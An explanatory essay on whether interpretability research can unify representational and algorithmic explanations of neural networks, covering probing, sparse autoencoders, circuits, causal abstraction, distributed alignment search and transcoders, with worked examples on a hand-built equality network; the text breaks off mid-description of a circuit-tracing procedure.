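# Whether interpretability research can be unified under one framework linking representations to algorithms

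## Two kinds of explanation and why they are hard to join

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training, not from instructions a programmer wrote. Anyone with a copy of the network can read those numbers, but a large language model has billions of them, and reading them explains almost nothing about why the model gives one answer and not another. Interpretability researchers look for explanations that a person can follow.

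Interpretability researchers look for two kinds of explanation. The first describes what information a network holds partway through its work. For example, a language model that has read half a sentence may keep a record of whether the subject was singular. The second describes the procedure that turns the input into the output. Researchers have mostly used different tools to find each kind, and the results do not fit together, even though it is natural to expect a single theory to cover both.

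*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) explicitly distinguishes semantic from algorithmic interpretation. Semantic interpretation is the study of what properties a network has learned to represent and how these contribute to its behaviour. Algorithmic interpretation is the study of what operations the network performs over its representations and what algorithm those operations form. Plainer names for the two are representational explanation and algorithmic explanation.

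Davies and Khakzar take their framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* described information-processing systems at three levels. The level of computational theory states the system's goal as a transformation from inputs to outputs. The level of implementation covers how a physical or software medium realises the system. Between them, Marr placed a single level for representations and algorithms, which covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. Davies and Khakzar split this middle level in two. They also point out that, without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially. One can accurately call the network's internal numbers "the representation" and the whole calculation "the algorithm" without explaining anything.

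### A network that fits on a page

A simple equality task illustrates the difference. Given four objects, a, b, c and d, the task is to decide whether the first pair stands in the same relation as the second, written (a==b)==(c==d). The answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and False if they match in only one. Psychologists have used versions of this task since David Premack's work in 1983 to test whether infants and animals can reason about relations between relations. The obvious procedure is to compare a with b, compare c with d, and then compare the two results.

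Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote out a network for this task that anyone can run with pencil and paper. Like most networks it works in layers, each a list of numbers. The numbers are activations, and they change with every input. Each position in the list is a neuron. The weights stay fixed, and say how much each activation in one layer adds to or subtracts from each activation in the next. After summing, the network applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The first layer computes

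h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(c − d), h₄ = ReLU(d − c).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum is the distance |a − b|. Likewise h₃ + h₄ is |c − d|. The second layer computes

k₁ = ReLU(|a − b| − |c − d|), k₂ = ReLU(|c − d| − |a − b|), k₃ = |a − b|, k₄ = |c − d|,

and the output is y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). A zero means True and anything above zero means False. With inputs of 0 and 1, the four kinds of case run like this:

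| Input (a, b, c, d) | First layer | Second layer | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | True |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | True |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | False |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | False |

### Reading information out of activations

Probing is the standard way to find out what information a layer holds. A researcher collects the layer's activations on many inputs and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each input from its activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that property.

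On the equality network, a probe for a==b would be perfectly accurate at either layer. In the second layer it needs only k₃, which is zero exactly when a equals b. Yet if the inputs are limited to 0 and 1, deleting k₃ changes none of the network's answers, because k₁ and k₂ are enough to determine them. The probe can therefore succeed by reading information that the answers do not depend on. Davies and Khakzar regard this as perhaps the most important weakness of probing, which measures what someone can predict from a representation but not whether the network uses it.

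Whether the network uses something can also depend on which inputs one tries. For the input (3, 0, 1, 0), which consists of two unequal pairs, the same network correctly outputs True, but without k₃ it outputs False. A claim that a network uses something therefore needs to state the range of inputs it covers, and a probe's accuracy score does not supply that range.

The choice of probe also causes trouble. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum and checks it against a threshold, cannot read a==b from the raw inputs 0 and 1. It can after the first layer, by applying a threshold to h₁ + h₂. A more flexible probe could get a==b from the raw inputs, before the network has calculated anything, so its success would not show that the network had computed a==b. Davies and Khakzar report a long-running dispute over this issue. Linear probes are less likely to compute the answer themselves, but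 networks are non-linear and may well store some information in non-linear form.

Causal probing tries to establish whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in it. In amnesic probing, a method of Yanai Elazar and colleagues, the researcher erases from a layer everything that a linear probe could use to predict a property, runs the rest of the network, and observes how the output changes. This improves on probing alone because it tests dependence directly. But probes can often recover the erased property from later layers, which means the erasure was incomplete. Stronger erasure risks damaging other information too, and a change in behaviour would then prove little about the property.

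### Features that share neurons

Each neuron in the hand-built network has one clear meaning, but neurons in trained networks rarely do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are the main reason the field stopped treating the neuron as its basic unit. The usual replacement is the feature, a single property that the network represents. Many researchers assume that a feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across many neurons that can be present to a greater or lesser degree, but this assumption is contested. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three current hypotheses about where information is located: in individual neurons, in linear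 subspaces (sets of directions), or in arbitrary non-linear regions.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network mixes its features because it has more features to store than neurons, so it packs them along overlapping directions. For example, a layer of two neurons can hold three features by giving each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the original strengths exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come out at half strength. The method therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together.

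Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model that researchers at the AI company Anthropic used to study this. The model compresses a long list of features x into a shorter list z = Wx, then approximately reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀz + β), where W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is its transpose and β is a set of constants. Training minimises the sum over features of aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where aᵢ is the importance of feature i. If the features' directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a layer could hold only as many features as it has neurons. But the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large layer could hold very many features, with some interference between them.

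A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network designed to unpack a layer's activations, on the assumption that networks store things this way. It rewrites the activations as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a learned dictionary with far more entries than the layer has neurons. Nearly all the f's are zero on any one input. The method's great advantage over probing is that nobody has to say in advance which properties to look for. But the dictionary entries have no labels, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs that most strongly activate each one and guess what they share.

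The best-known result is probably that of Adly Templeton and colleagues, who in 2024 trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a version of the Claude language model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated answers. Davies and Khakzar accept the example but ask how many of the millions of features are as clear. They add that labels do not carry over, so researchers have to interpret the features again for each new model, layer or dictionary. A dictionary also does not join the two kinds of explanation, because it lists the features present in a layer but not how they produce the features of the next, which an algorithmic explanation has to describe.

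### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers usually study a network's algorithms by looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. Most language models are transformers, and in these the parts are often attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. One of the first circuits researchers found in a transformer language model continues repeated sequences. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text that now ends with "Petunia Durs", the circuit predicts "ley".

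Researchers test whether a part belongs to a circuit by changing the part's output. Ablation sets the output to zero or to its average over some set of inputs. Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces the part's output on one input with its output on another.

In the equality network, accuracy after ablation shows that the neurons h₁ and h₂ matter, but not what they represent. Setting both to zero reduces accuracy over the sixteen possible inputs of 0s and 1s from 100 to 50 per cent, and so does setting them to their averages (0.25 each). But the two ablations cause opposite mistakes. Zero stands for "a equals b", so with zeros the network behaves as though a and b always matched. The averages add up to more than zero, so with averages it behaves as though a and b always differed.

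Patching does better, since it uses values that occur in actual runs. Replacing h₁ and h₂ in a run on (0, 0, 1, 1) with their values from a run on (1, 0, 1, 1) flips the answer from True to False. This should happen if the pair carries a==b, but also if it carries separate copies of a and b that some later part compares. One successful patch cannot distinguish between these accounts, which imply different procedures.

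*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests a network trained on the equality task and a language model, BERT, tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's sentence pairs differed in a single word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. The researchers swapped activations along learned directions between runs and measured how often the network's output then matched what a proposed algorithm would have produced, a share they call interchange intervention accuracy. For BERT it reached 100 per cent with an algorithm containing a variable for "the first word entails the second", so the model appeared to represent the relation between the words.

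The researchers then examined what information the directions they had found contained. In BERT, part of them encoded the identity of the first word with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. The directions as a whole could be split almost completely into two separate word identities, which BERT had not yet compared. In the equality network, the same test gave 50 or 51 per cent accuracy, about the level of chance, which suggests that the network had already discarded the objects' identities and kept only whether they matched. The interventions were equally successful in both networks, but the researchers had to examine the representations to find that they contained quite different information.

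### Why the two do not simply add up

The first obstacle to combining the two kinds of study on the same network is that they tend to describe different parts of it. Sparse autoencoders give directions that cut across neurons, while circuits often consist of whole attention heads, and a circuit made only of attention heads leaves out whatever the network's other layers compute. The choice of parts can determine the result. Geiger and colleagues looked for the two comparisons a==b and c==d in their trained network. A brute-force search over whole groups of neurons reached at most 60 per cent accuracy, while rotated directions in the same layer reached 100 per cent.

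Both kinds of study have also depended on guesses made beforehand. A researcher who uses a probe must first choose which property to look for. Davies and Khakzar observed in 2024 that, for every circuit they knew of in a full-sized language model, researchers had needed a complete description of the algorithm before they could find the circuit. If a guess in one kind of study is wrong, the other kind will not necessarily correct it.

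A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a representation. Geiger and colleagues, following criteria that Harding summarised in 2023, require three things of an internal state that represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The equality algorithm's variable for a==b meets all three requirements. It tracks whether a equals b, the last comparison depends on it, and if an experimenter forces it to False when a and b match, the answer comes out wrong. The second requirement is a claim about procedure, so on this view a representational explanation is incomplete until it includes part of an algorithmic one. A high probe score establishes only the first requirement. For someone who uses "representation" to mean only decodable information, the two explanations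 are much easier to keep separate, and some apparent disagreements about unification may come from these different definitions.

### What it would mean to unify them

"Unify" covers at least three ambitions, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

The most modest form of unification is a shared formal language in which researchers can state both kinds of claim and compare the methods behind them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) offers one, and expresses activation patching, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and several other techniques as cases of a single mathematical relation. Such a language would help a good deal with confusion between methods, but it can express false explanations as easily as true ones.

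Others want a common unit of analysis that both carries information and takes part in the procedure. Geiger and colleagues call it a vexed question whether that unit should be an activation, a direction or an entire component, and they deliberately leave it for experiments to settle.

The most demanding aim is a theory that predicts which algorithm a network runs from what it represents and in what form, or the reverse. The hand-built network shows why this is hard. Changing the last set of weights so that y = k₃ + k₄ makes the network compute whether both pairs match instead. On (1, 0, 0, 1), it now outputs False where the original output True. Every activation in both hidden layers stays the same, so even a full inventory of what those layers hold could not reveal the change. A predictive theory would also need facts about how later layers use the information, or some reason why training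 produces certain combinations of representation and algorithm and not others.

Davies and Khakzar reviewed the attempts at unification that existed in 2024 and found the evidence unconvincing. Each study had either kept to toy models and simplified tasks or intervened in only one layer of a larger network. In their judgement, nobody had yet demonstrated a method that could follow a real model as it transforms representations from layer to layer, and without one there is no algorithmic explanation to unify. By August 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues could list work on language models covering arithmetic, factual recall and the tracking of which attribute belongs to which entity. This is a considerably wider range of tasks, but it does not by itself show that a method can follow representations across layers.

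Researchers have since taken four approaches to the problem. Some propose causal abstraction as the common framework. It tests whether a simple causal model still matches a network when corresponding interventions are made on both. Others would first identify the network's own parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into components, work out what each does, and then check their explanations. A third group looks for the link in compositional structure. Explanatory pluralists doubt that one framework should cover everything and would keep several.

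## The case for causal abstraction as the common framework

An algorithm and a network are both systems in which some quantities determine others. Causal abstraction uses this similarity, so a researcher can make corresponding changes to each and compare the results. Representations are the quantities, and operations are how those quantities depend on each other, so a single claim can cover both representations and operations.

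### An algorithm as a causal model

A causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of others. An arrow runs from X to Y if Y's mechanism depends on X. For the equality task, the obvious procedure has four input variables (a, b, c and d), two intermediate variables and an output:

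P = (a == b), Q = (c == d), R = (P == Q).

Each variable stands for something the system represents. P, for example, represents whether the first pair match. Each mechanism stands for an operation, and the arrows into a variable show which representations that operation uses. Proposing the model therefore means claiming both what information exists halfway through the computation and what happens to it next.

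An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Forcing P to False cuts it off from a and b, so R depends only on Q.

A network is a causal model too, with neurons as variables and weighted sums as mechanisms. To compare it with the algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment. In *Causal Abstraction*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, Geiger and colleagues build one from two ingredients. They assign a group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm, with no neuron in more than one group, and set aside any neurons that are left. They then give each variable an alignment map, written π, which translates the activations of its group into one of the variable's values. For the hand-built equality network, an alignment looks like this:

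| Variable | Neurons | Alignment map |
|---|---|---|
| P | h₁, h₂ | True if both are zero, otherwise False |
| Q | h₃, h₄ | True if both are zero, otherwise False |
| R | y | True if y is zero, otherwise False |

The inputs translate to themselves, and the four neurons of the second layer belong to no variable. Together, the maps form a function τ that turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. A second function, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

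τ(N after i) = A after ω(i).

If an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, an experimenter can change the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the change first and run the algorithm, and reach the same state either way.

Moving from network to algorithm in this way discards detail, and Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment does so by some combination of three operations. It can drop variables, as it does here with the second layer; merge several variables into one, as with h₁ and h₂; and merge values, so that (4, 0), (0, 1) and every other unequal pair of activations become False.

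### One intervention worked through

On the base input (1, 1, 0, 5), the first pair matches and the second does not, so P is True, Q is False and the algorithm outputs False. On the source input (4, 0, 2, 2), P is False. An interchange intervention puts that value of P into the run on the base input. P and Q are now both False, so they are equal and the algorithm outputs True.

For the network to match, the corresponding swap must also turn its answer to True. On the base input, its first layer is (0, 0, 0, 5) and y is 0.05, which means False. On the source input, the first layer is (4, 0, 0, 0). The experimenter copies the source's h₁ and h₂ into the base run, making the first layer (4, 0, 0, 5), then runs the rest of the network. The second layer becomes (0, 1, 4, 5), so y = ReLU(1 − 3.96 − 4.95) = 0, which means True.

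The correct answer to both original inputs was False. The network could not have passed by repeating its answer to either of them, which makes this kind of swap a stricter test than checking ordinary behaviour.

Few trained networks match on every swap, so researchers report a proportion. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

IIA = average over swaps i of [output of N after i = output of A after ω(i)],

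where the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not. With only three possible objects, there are already 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one comparison, and 531,441 for swapping both comparisons from separate sources. For a language model, IIA is therefore an estimate from a sample, and it depends on which inputs the researcher samples.

The hand-built network also shows that a hypothesis can have an IIA well above zero even when it fails badly. With inputs of 0 and 1, the alignment in the table has an IIA of 100 per cent for P. Suppose a researcher instead located P in the neuron k₃, from which a probe can read a==b perfectly. Of the 256 combinations of base and source, 160 would still match, an IIA of 62.5 per cent. But in half of all combinations the two inputs agree on P, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual correct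 answer. Of the 128 swaps that do change P, only 32 match. The test therefore correctly rejects k₃ as the location of the comparison, which the probe could not do.

Swaps can also expose errors that ordinary tests miss. The network correctly outputs False for (2, 2, 300, 0) and for (1, 0, 3, 3). Copying h₁ and h₂ from the second run into the first leaves two unequal pairs, so the algorithm outputs True, but the network calculates y = ReLU(299 − 297.99) = 1.01 and still outputs False. The network's output is wrong whenever both pairs are unequal and the difference within one is more than 199 times the difference within the other. The equality algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of this network only over a limited range of inputs.

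### Searching for an alignment

In that network, each variable has its own neurons by design. Training rarely produces this separation, so a search over whole neurons can miss a structure that exists.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

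and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first variable. The algorithm now has two true inputs and outputs True. Copying h₁ from the source gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers False. But if the experimenter first rotates both pairs of activations back by 20 degrees, the coordinates become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The total is 1.88 and the answer is True. The network did hold p and q separately, but in directions that cut across its neurons.

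Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm and picks a layer where one or more of its variables might be.
2. A matrix **Q** rotates the layer's n activations into n new coordinates. Rotation loses no information, so it can always be undone. The researcher reserves some coordinates for each variable and leaves the others unassigned.
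3. The network runs on a base input and a source input. The researcher rotates both sets of activations, copies the coordinates reserved for one variable from source to base, rotates back, and lets the network finish.
4. The algorithm runs with the same swap, and its output becomes the target.
5. A loss function (cross-entropy) measures how far the network's output is from the target. Gradient descent adjusts **Q** to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with new pairs of inputs.

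This training changes only **Q** and leaves the network's own weights fixed, so the search can find a structure in the network but cannot put one there. The unassigned coordinates also matter, because a real network has plenty of activity that makes no difference to the behaviour under study. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these coordinates as a separate subspace for that activity.

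The targets in step 4 come from the algorithm, so gradient descent optimises for directions that support the hypothesis, and these may work only for the inputs used in the search. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues warn that this risk grows as the search tools become more powerful. Testing on new swaps helps, but they need to differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

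### Larger models

The first version of DAS was awkward to use on a large network because researchers had to find by trial and error how many coordinates each variable needed. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues removed this step in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). Their method, Boundless DAS, gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy in. It learns these weights along with the rotation, so it also learns the size of each variable's subspace.

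Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of saying whether a price falls between two limits. A person would probably check the price against each limit and answer yes if it passes both checks. They found an alignment between Alpaca and an algorithm with two true-or-false variables, one for each check. Alpaca is now an old and small model, but the result mattered because nobody had built or trained the model specially for the experiment.

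This answers only part of Davies and Khakzar's 2024 complaint, which was about both size and following representations from layer to layer. DAS rotates a single vector of activations, so one successful search shows that a variable is present at one place and affects the answer. It does not show how earlier layers produced the variable or what later layers do with it.

The definitions allow an algorithm to have a long chain of variables, each aligned with a different layer. Swapping the value of one variable should then change the later variables as well as the final output. IIA in its usual form compares only the outputs, so establishing the whole chain requires checking the intermediate values separately or running swaps at every variable.

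Recent work has made more progress on whether an alignment is informative about inputs outside the original experiment. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who located causal variables using only linear maps and then used those variables to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as the price task with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The model tended to answer correctly when it had matched the unfamiliar input to its existing procedure. This is good evidence that some alignments identify something the model relies on, because an alignment that merely fitted the original examples would be unlikely to predict behavior on prices in lira.

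### Other methods in the same language

A common framework also has to cover the methods researchers already use. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues express each of about a dozen such methods as a comparison between a network and a simpler causal model.

Activation patching already has this form. Path patching changes what one component receives from another without changing what the rest of the network receives, and it can be written as a sequence of nested swaps.

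Ablation corresponds to a model with three variables: an input, an output, and a switch that records whether the experimenter has disabled the chosen part. The output depends on the input and the switch. Circuit analysis has the same form, except that the switch records whether everything outside the circuit is disabled, and the experimenter tests whether the behaviour survives. Describing the methods this way makes their limits obvious. The three-variable model has no variable for the concept that the disabled part is supposed to represent, so ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

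Causal abstraction can treat a sparse autoencoder as a translation between a layer's activations and a set of features. The encoder turns activations into features, and the decoder turns them back. If the decoder restored the activations exactly, the features would be a new description of the same layer, and an experimenter could swap them as in DAS. Because there is always some reconstruction error, Geiger and colleagues treat the translation as approximate. A researcher must still find out which features, if any, correspond to the variables of an algorithm. One technique, differential binary masking, learns which features to include in a swap by comparing the network's output with the algorithm's. The sparse autoencoder, a representational method, thus supplies candidate variables, and interchange interventions test what part they play in a procedure.

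Activation steering is harder to fit into the framework. Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, much as Templeton and colleagues amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Geiger and colleagues include steering by letting ω translate this kind of intervention in place of swaps, but they say that the two do not provide the same evidence. A swap uses only activations that some input produces, while steering can push the network into states that no input would cause. If a neuron has the same activation on every input, swapping it never changes anything, yet turning it up might change the output a great deal. Steering that neuron could control the network, but it would reveal nothing about how the network normally reaches its answers.

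The framework also has something to say about what the parts of a network are. Whichever unit a researcher chooses, Geiger and colleagues require the parts to be separable, in a sense that they define with two rules:

- Changing two different parts must give the same result in either order.
- Changing the same part twice must leave only the effect of the later change.

Individual neurons, perpendicular directions, attention heads and the digits of a number all qualify. If a neuron's activation is 472, setting the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 5 gives 495 in either order, so the neuron could hold three separate variables, one for each digit. Reversing a true-or-false value does not qualify as setting a part, because a second reversal restores the original value. On this account, a feature is any variable that obeys the two rules and that a researcher can reach by reversibly translating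 the activations.

Geiger and colleagues keep this definition broad because they do not want a theory to rule out non-linear features before anyone has looked for them. But this breadth makes the resulting unity uneven. Ablation, steering and DAS all become cases of one mathematical relation, though the simple model behind an ablation has a switch instead of the variables with content found in the model behind DAS. Of the two, only DAS connects a representational explanation to an algorithmic one. The common language is useful for showing when a method makes this connection, but restating a method in it does not supply whichever explanation is missing.

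### The philosophical argument

Philosophers of mind had been arguing about a version of this problem since the 1960s. They asked what must be true of a physical system, such as a brain, for it to carry out a particular computation. One early answer was that there must be a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are so easy to find that almost any system would count as carrying out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation.

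Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's idea. They propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system once the system's variables are translated. The translation is needed because the relevant variables in trained networks often appear only after a rotation.

The argument for this definition rests on the view that explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it. With a good causal explanation, someone can work out what would have happened if things had been different and, in principle, control the outcome. An algorithm that is an abstraction of a network allows both, because every "what if" question about the algorithm has a counterpart in the network, and the answers agree.

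The same definition gives an account of representation. If the inputs and outputs already have meanings, the variable P gets its meaning from its place between them, and a group of neurons that plays P's role in a network takes on the same meaning. This is the framework's closest link between representational and algorithmic explanation, because researchers learn what an internal state represents by finding its role in an algorithm.

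If a network can misrepresent its inputs, IIA cannot be the only criterion for choosing between explanations. Suppose the equality algorithm describes a network perfectly except on one pair of unequal objects, which puts the network into the state it normally enters for equal ones. The natural description is that the network misrepresents this pair as equal. But a slightly different algorithm that treats the pair as a special case would match the network exactly, and under that algorithm there would be no misrepresentation. Calling the network's response a mistake therefore requires preferring the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and suggest that simpler algorithms may be better guides to what a system will do next.

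They also describe a circuit for which their definition gives an uncomfortable result. The circuit computes P from a and b, but nothing else in the circuit uses P. A separate variable computes the final answer R directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Nothing in the circuit computes Q, but Q is easy to recover because it is True exactly when P and R agree. With Q defined this way, the circuit has a translation that matches the original algorithm. To force P to True in the translated version, an experimenter must fix P in the circuit and also rewire R so that it computes only c==d. This is far more invasive than changing an activation, and many people would deny that the circuit really compares the two pairs and then compares the results.

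Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the system does implement the algorithm, in a minimal sense, but that not every implementation is a good explanation. If the only aim were to control one system on a fixed set of inputs, they argue, it would be hard to ask for more than their definition provides. But researchers usually want to know how the system will behave on new inputs or after further training. In their example, a child can judge whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. Suppose she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces. A convoluted translation between the algorithm and the system's states, worked out for shapes and faces, gives no reason to expect this. To support such predictions, the algorithm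 has to use states that are, in their words, "native to how the system works".

This is a substantial concession, because it means that causal role alone does not settle which explanation is best. Researchers also need to know how a system learns and which states it naturally uses. The definition of causal abstraction includes neither, so it is incomplete as a unifying theory by its defenders' own account. Some restriction on the translations is necessary, since Sutter and colleagues have proved that without one the relation holds between almost any network and any algorithm that solves its task.

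### Where the algorithm comes from

Both DAS and the definition of IIA require an algorithm specified in advance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS among "what-then-where" methods, which start from a candidate algorithm and look for a mapping between its states and the network's activations. A critic can fairly say that such a framework only checks explanations researchers have already proposed. If a model solves a problem in a way that no researcher has thought of, DAS will not find it.

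Checking whether a network implements an algorithm doesn't always settle the question, either. The "p and q" network failed the test when individual neurons were swapped, even though the proposed algorithm was right. A low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can mean that the algorithm is wrong, that the researcher looked in the wrong layer, or that the alignment needed a different kind of map. A high IIA is better evidence, but it doesn't single out one algorithm, because several can align with the same network.

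One possible answer to the critic is that the algorithm need not be written in advance. Geiger and colleagues define a procedure that constructs a high-level model from a network and an alignment, but the result is not always a valid abstraction. Suppose X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If the alignment treats both values of X as the same, the constructed model does not determine whether Y should be 2 or 3. Geiger and colleagues leave the question of when the construction succeeds to future work. Even when it does, someone has to supply the alignment, which requires a good guess about which parts and values to choose instead of a good guess about the algorithm.

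Their main defence is that, for many tasks, it is quite easy to devise a simple algorithm that a person can understand, but hard to tell whether the network actually uses it. Without a test, interpretability researchers risk giving plausible explanations that have nothing to do with what happens inside the model. Networks are also unusually well suited to testing, because experimenters can measure and change every part of them exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

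Another reason to expect some human guesses to be right is that people tend to propose short, general algorithms, and Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks also favour compact solutions as they learn. If both favour brevity, a researcher's first idea is more likely to resemble the network's solution than chance would suggest. The argument is reasonable, but it supports only a tendency, and a solution that is compact for a network may depend on operations that a person would not find simple.

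The defence works best for tasks like equality, arithmetic and price limits, where the person writing the algorithm knows what a correct procedure looks like. It is much weaker for summarising a text or detecting toxic language. Geiger and colleagues themselves say that researchers often have only a vague and partial idea of what such a task consists of. A researcher who cannot define the task is unlikely to guess the algorithm, so it may be necessary to find out what the network's parts are before proposing how they work together.

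## The case for finding the network's own parts first

Reverse engineering works in the opposite order from causal abstraction, finding the network's parts first and the algorithm last. Researchers usually split the network into parts without a particular task in mind. They don't have to guess the algorithm in advance, because on this view the algorithm is just the parts and their connections.

If researchers could find the network's own parts first, they would need no further theory to link representations to algorithms. What activates a part indicates what it represents, and its effect on later parts shows its role in the algorithm. Choosing the parts is difficult because a network's obvious divisions, such as its layers and attention heads, may not be the ones that matter. Researchers have tried learned features, pieces of the weights and, more recently, individual neurons, which most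 of the field had abandoned.

### Features with direct connections

Most work on learned features concerns transformers, which alternate layers of attention heads with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The MLPs contain the neurons and process the information that has arrived at each position in the text. Both kinds of layer read from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and add their results to it, so a later layer can use anything an earlier one wrote.

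A sparse autoencoder can list the features in the residual stream before and after an MLP, but connecting them still requires going through the MLP's neurons. A typical feature combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so one feature's effect on another depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that circuits built this way either become too large to study or fail to separate the network's behavior on one input from its general behavior.

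They propose replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP using only a few active features at a time. Given the MLP's input x, the transcoder computes a list of feature strengths z and then an output x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c,

where E and D are matrices of weights and b and c are constants. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models used in cell biology, gives the quantity that training minimises as

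‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the error in imitating the MLP. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets how much accuracy the transcoder gives up to keep most features at zero. A sparse autoencoder has a similar objective but is trained to reproduce its own input, so it learns what a layer represents rather than the computation that a transcoder learns to imitate.

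Each transcoder feature has a direction that it reads, which is a row of E, and a direction that it writes, which is a column of D. Suppose feature i in one layer writes dᵢ and feature j in a later layer reads eⱼ. Ignoring attention and the rescaling that transformers apply between layers, the direct effect of i on j is

zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ).

For example, if a feature for Texas writes (1, 0, 2) and a later feature reads (0.5, 1, 1), the dot product is 0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5. When a text activates the Texas feature at strength 3, that feature adds 7.5 to the later feature's input. It adds nothing on a text unrelated to Texas, but the connection is still 2.5.

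This formula contains both kinds of explanation. The strength zᵢ(x) changes with the input and measures how strongly a property is present. The dot product depends only on the weights and describes what the network does with that property whenever it appears. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

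### Tracing one answer through a model

A transcoder covers a single MLP, but a model computes its answer over many layers. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to whole models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. One feature, instead of ten copies, can then represent a property that persists through ten layers.

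Putting these features in place of every MLP gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Theirs chose the same next word or word fragment as the original only about half the time, which is too often wrong to explain individual answers. They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they want to study:

1. They run the original model and record how much each attention head takes from each position. They keep these amounts fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream.
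2. At each layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's actual output. They add the difference back as an error term, which has no interpretation.
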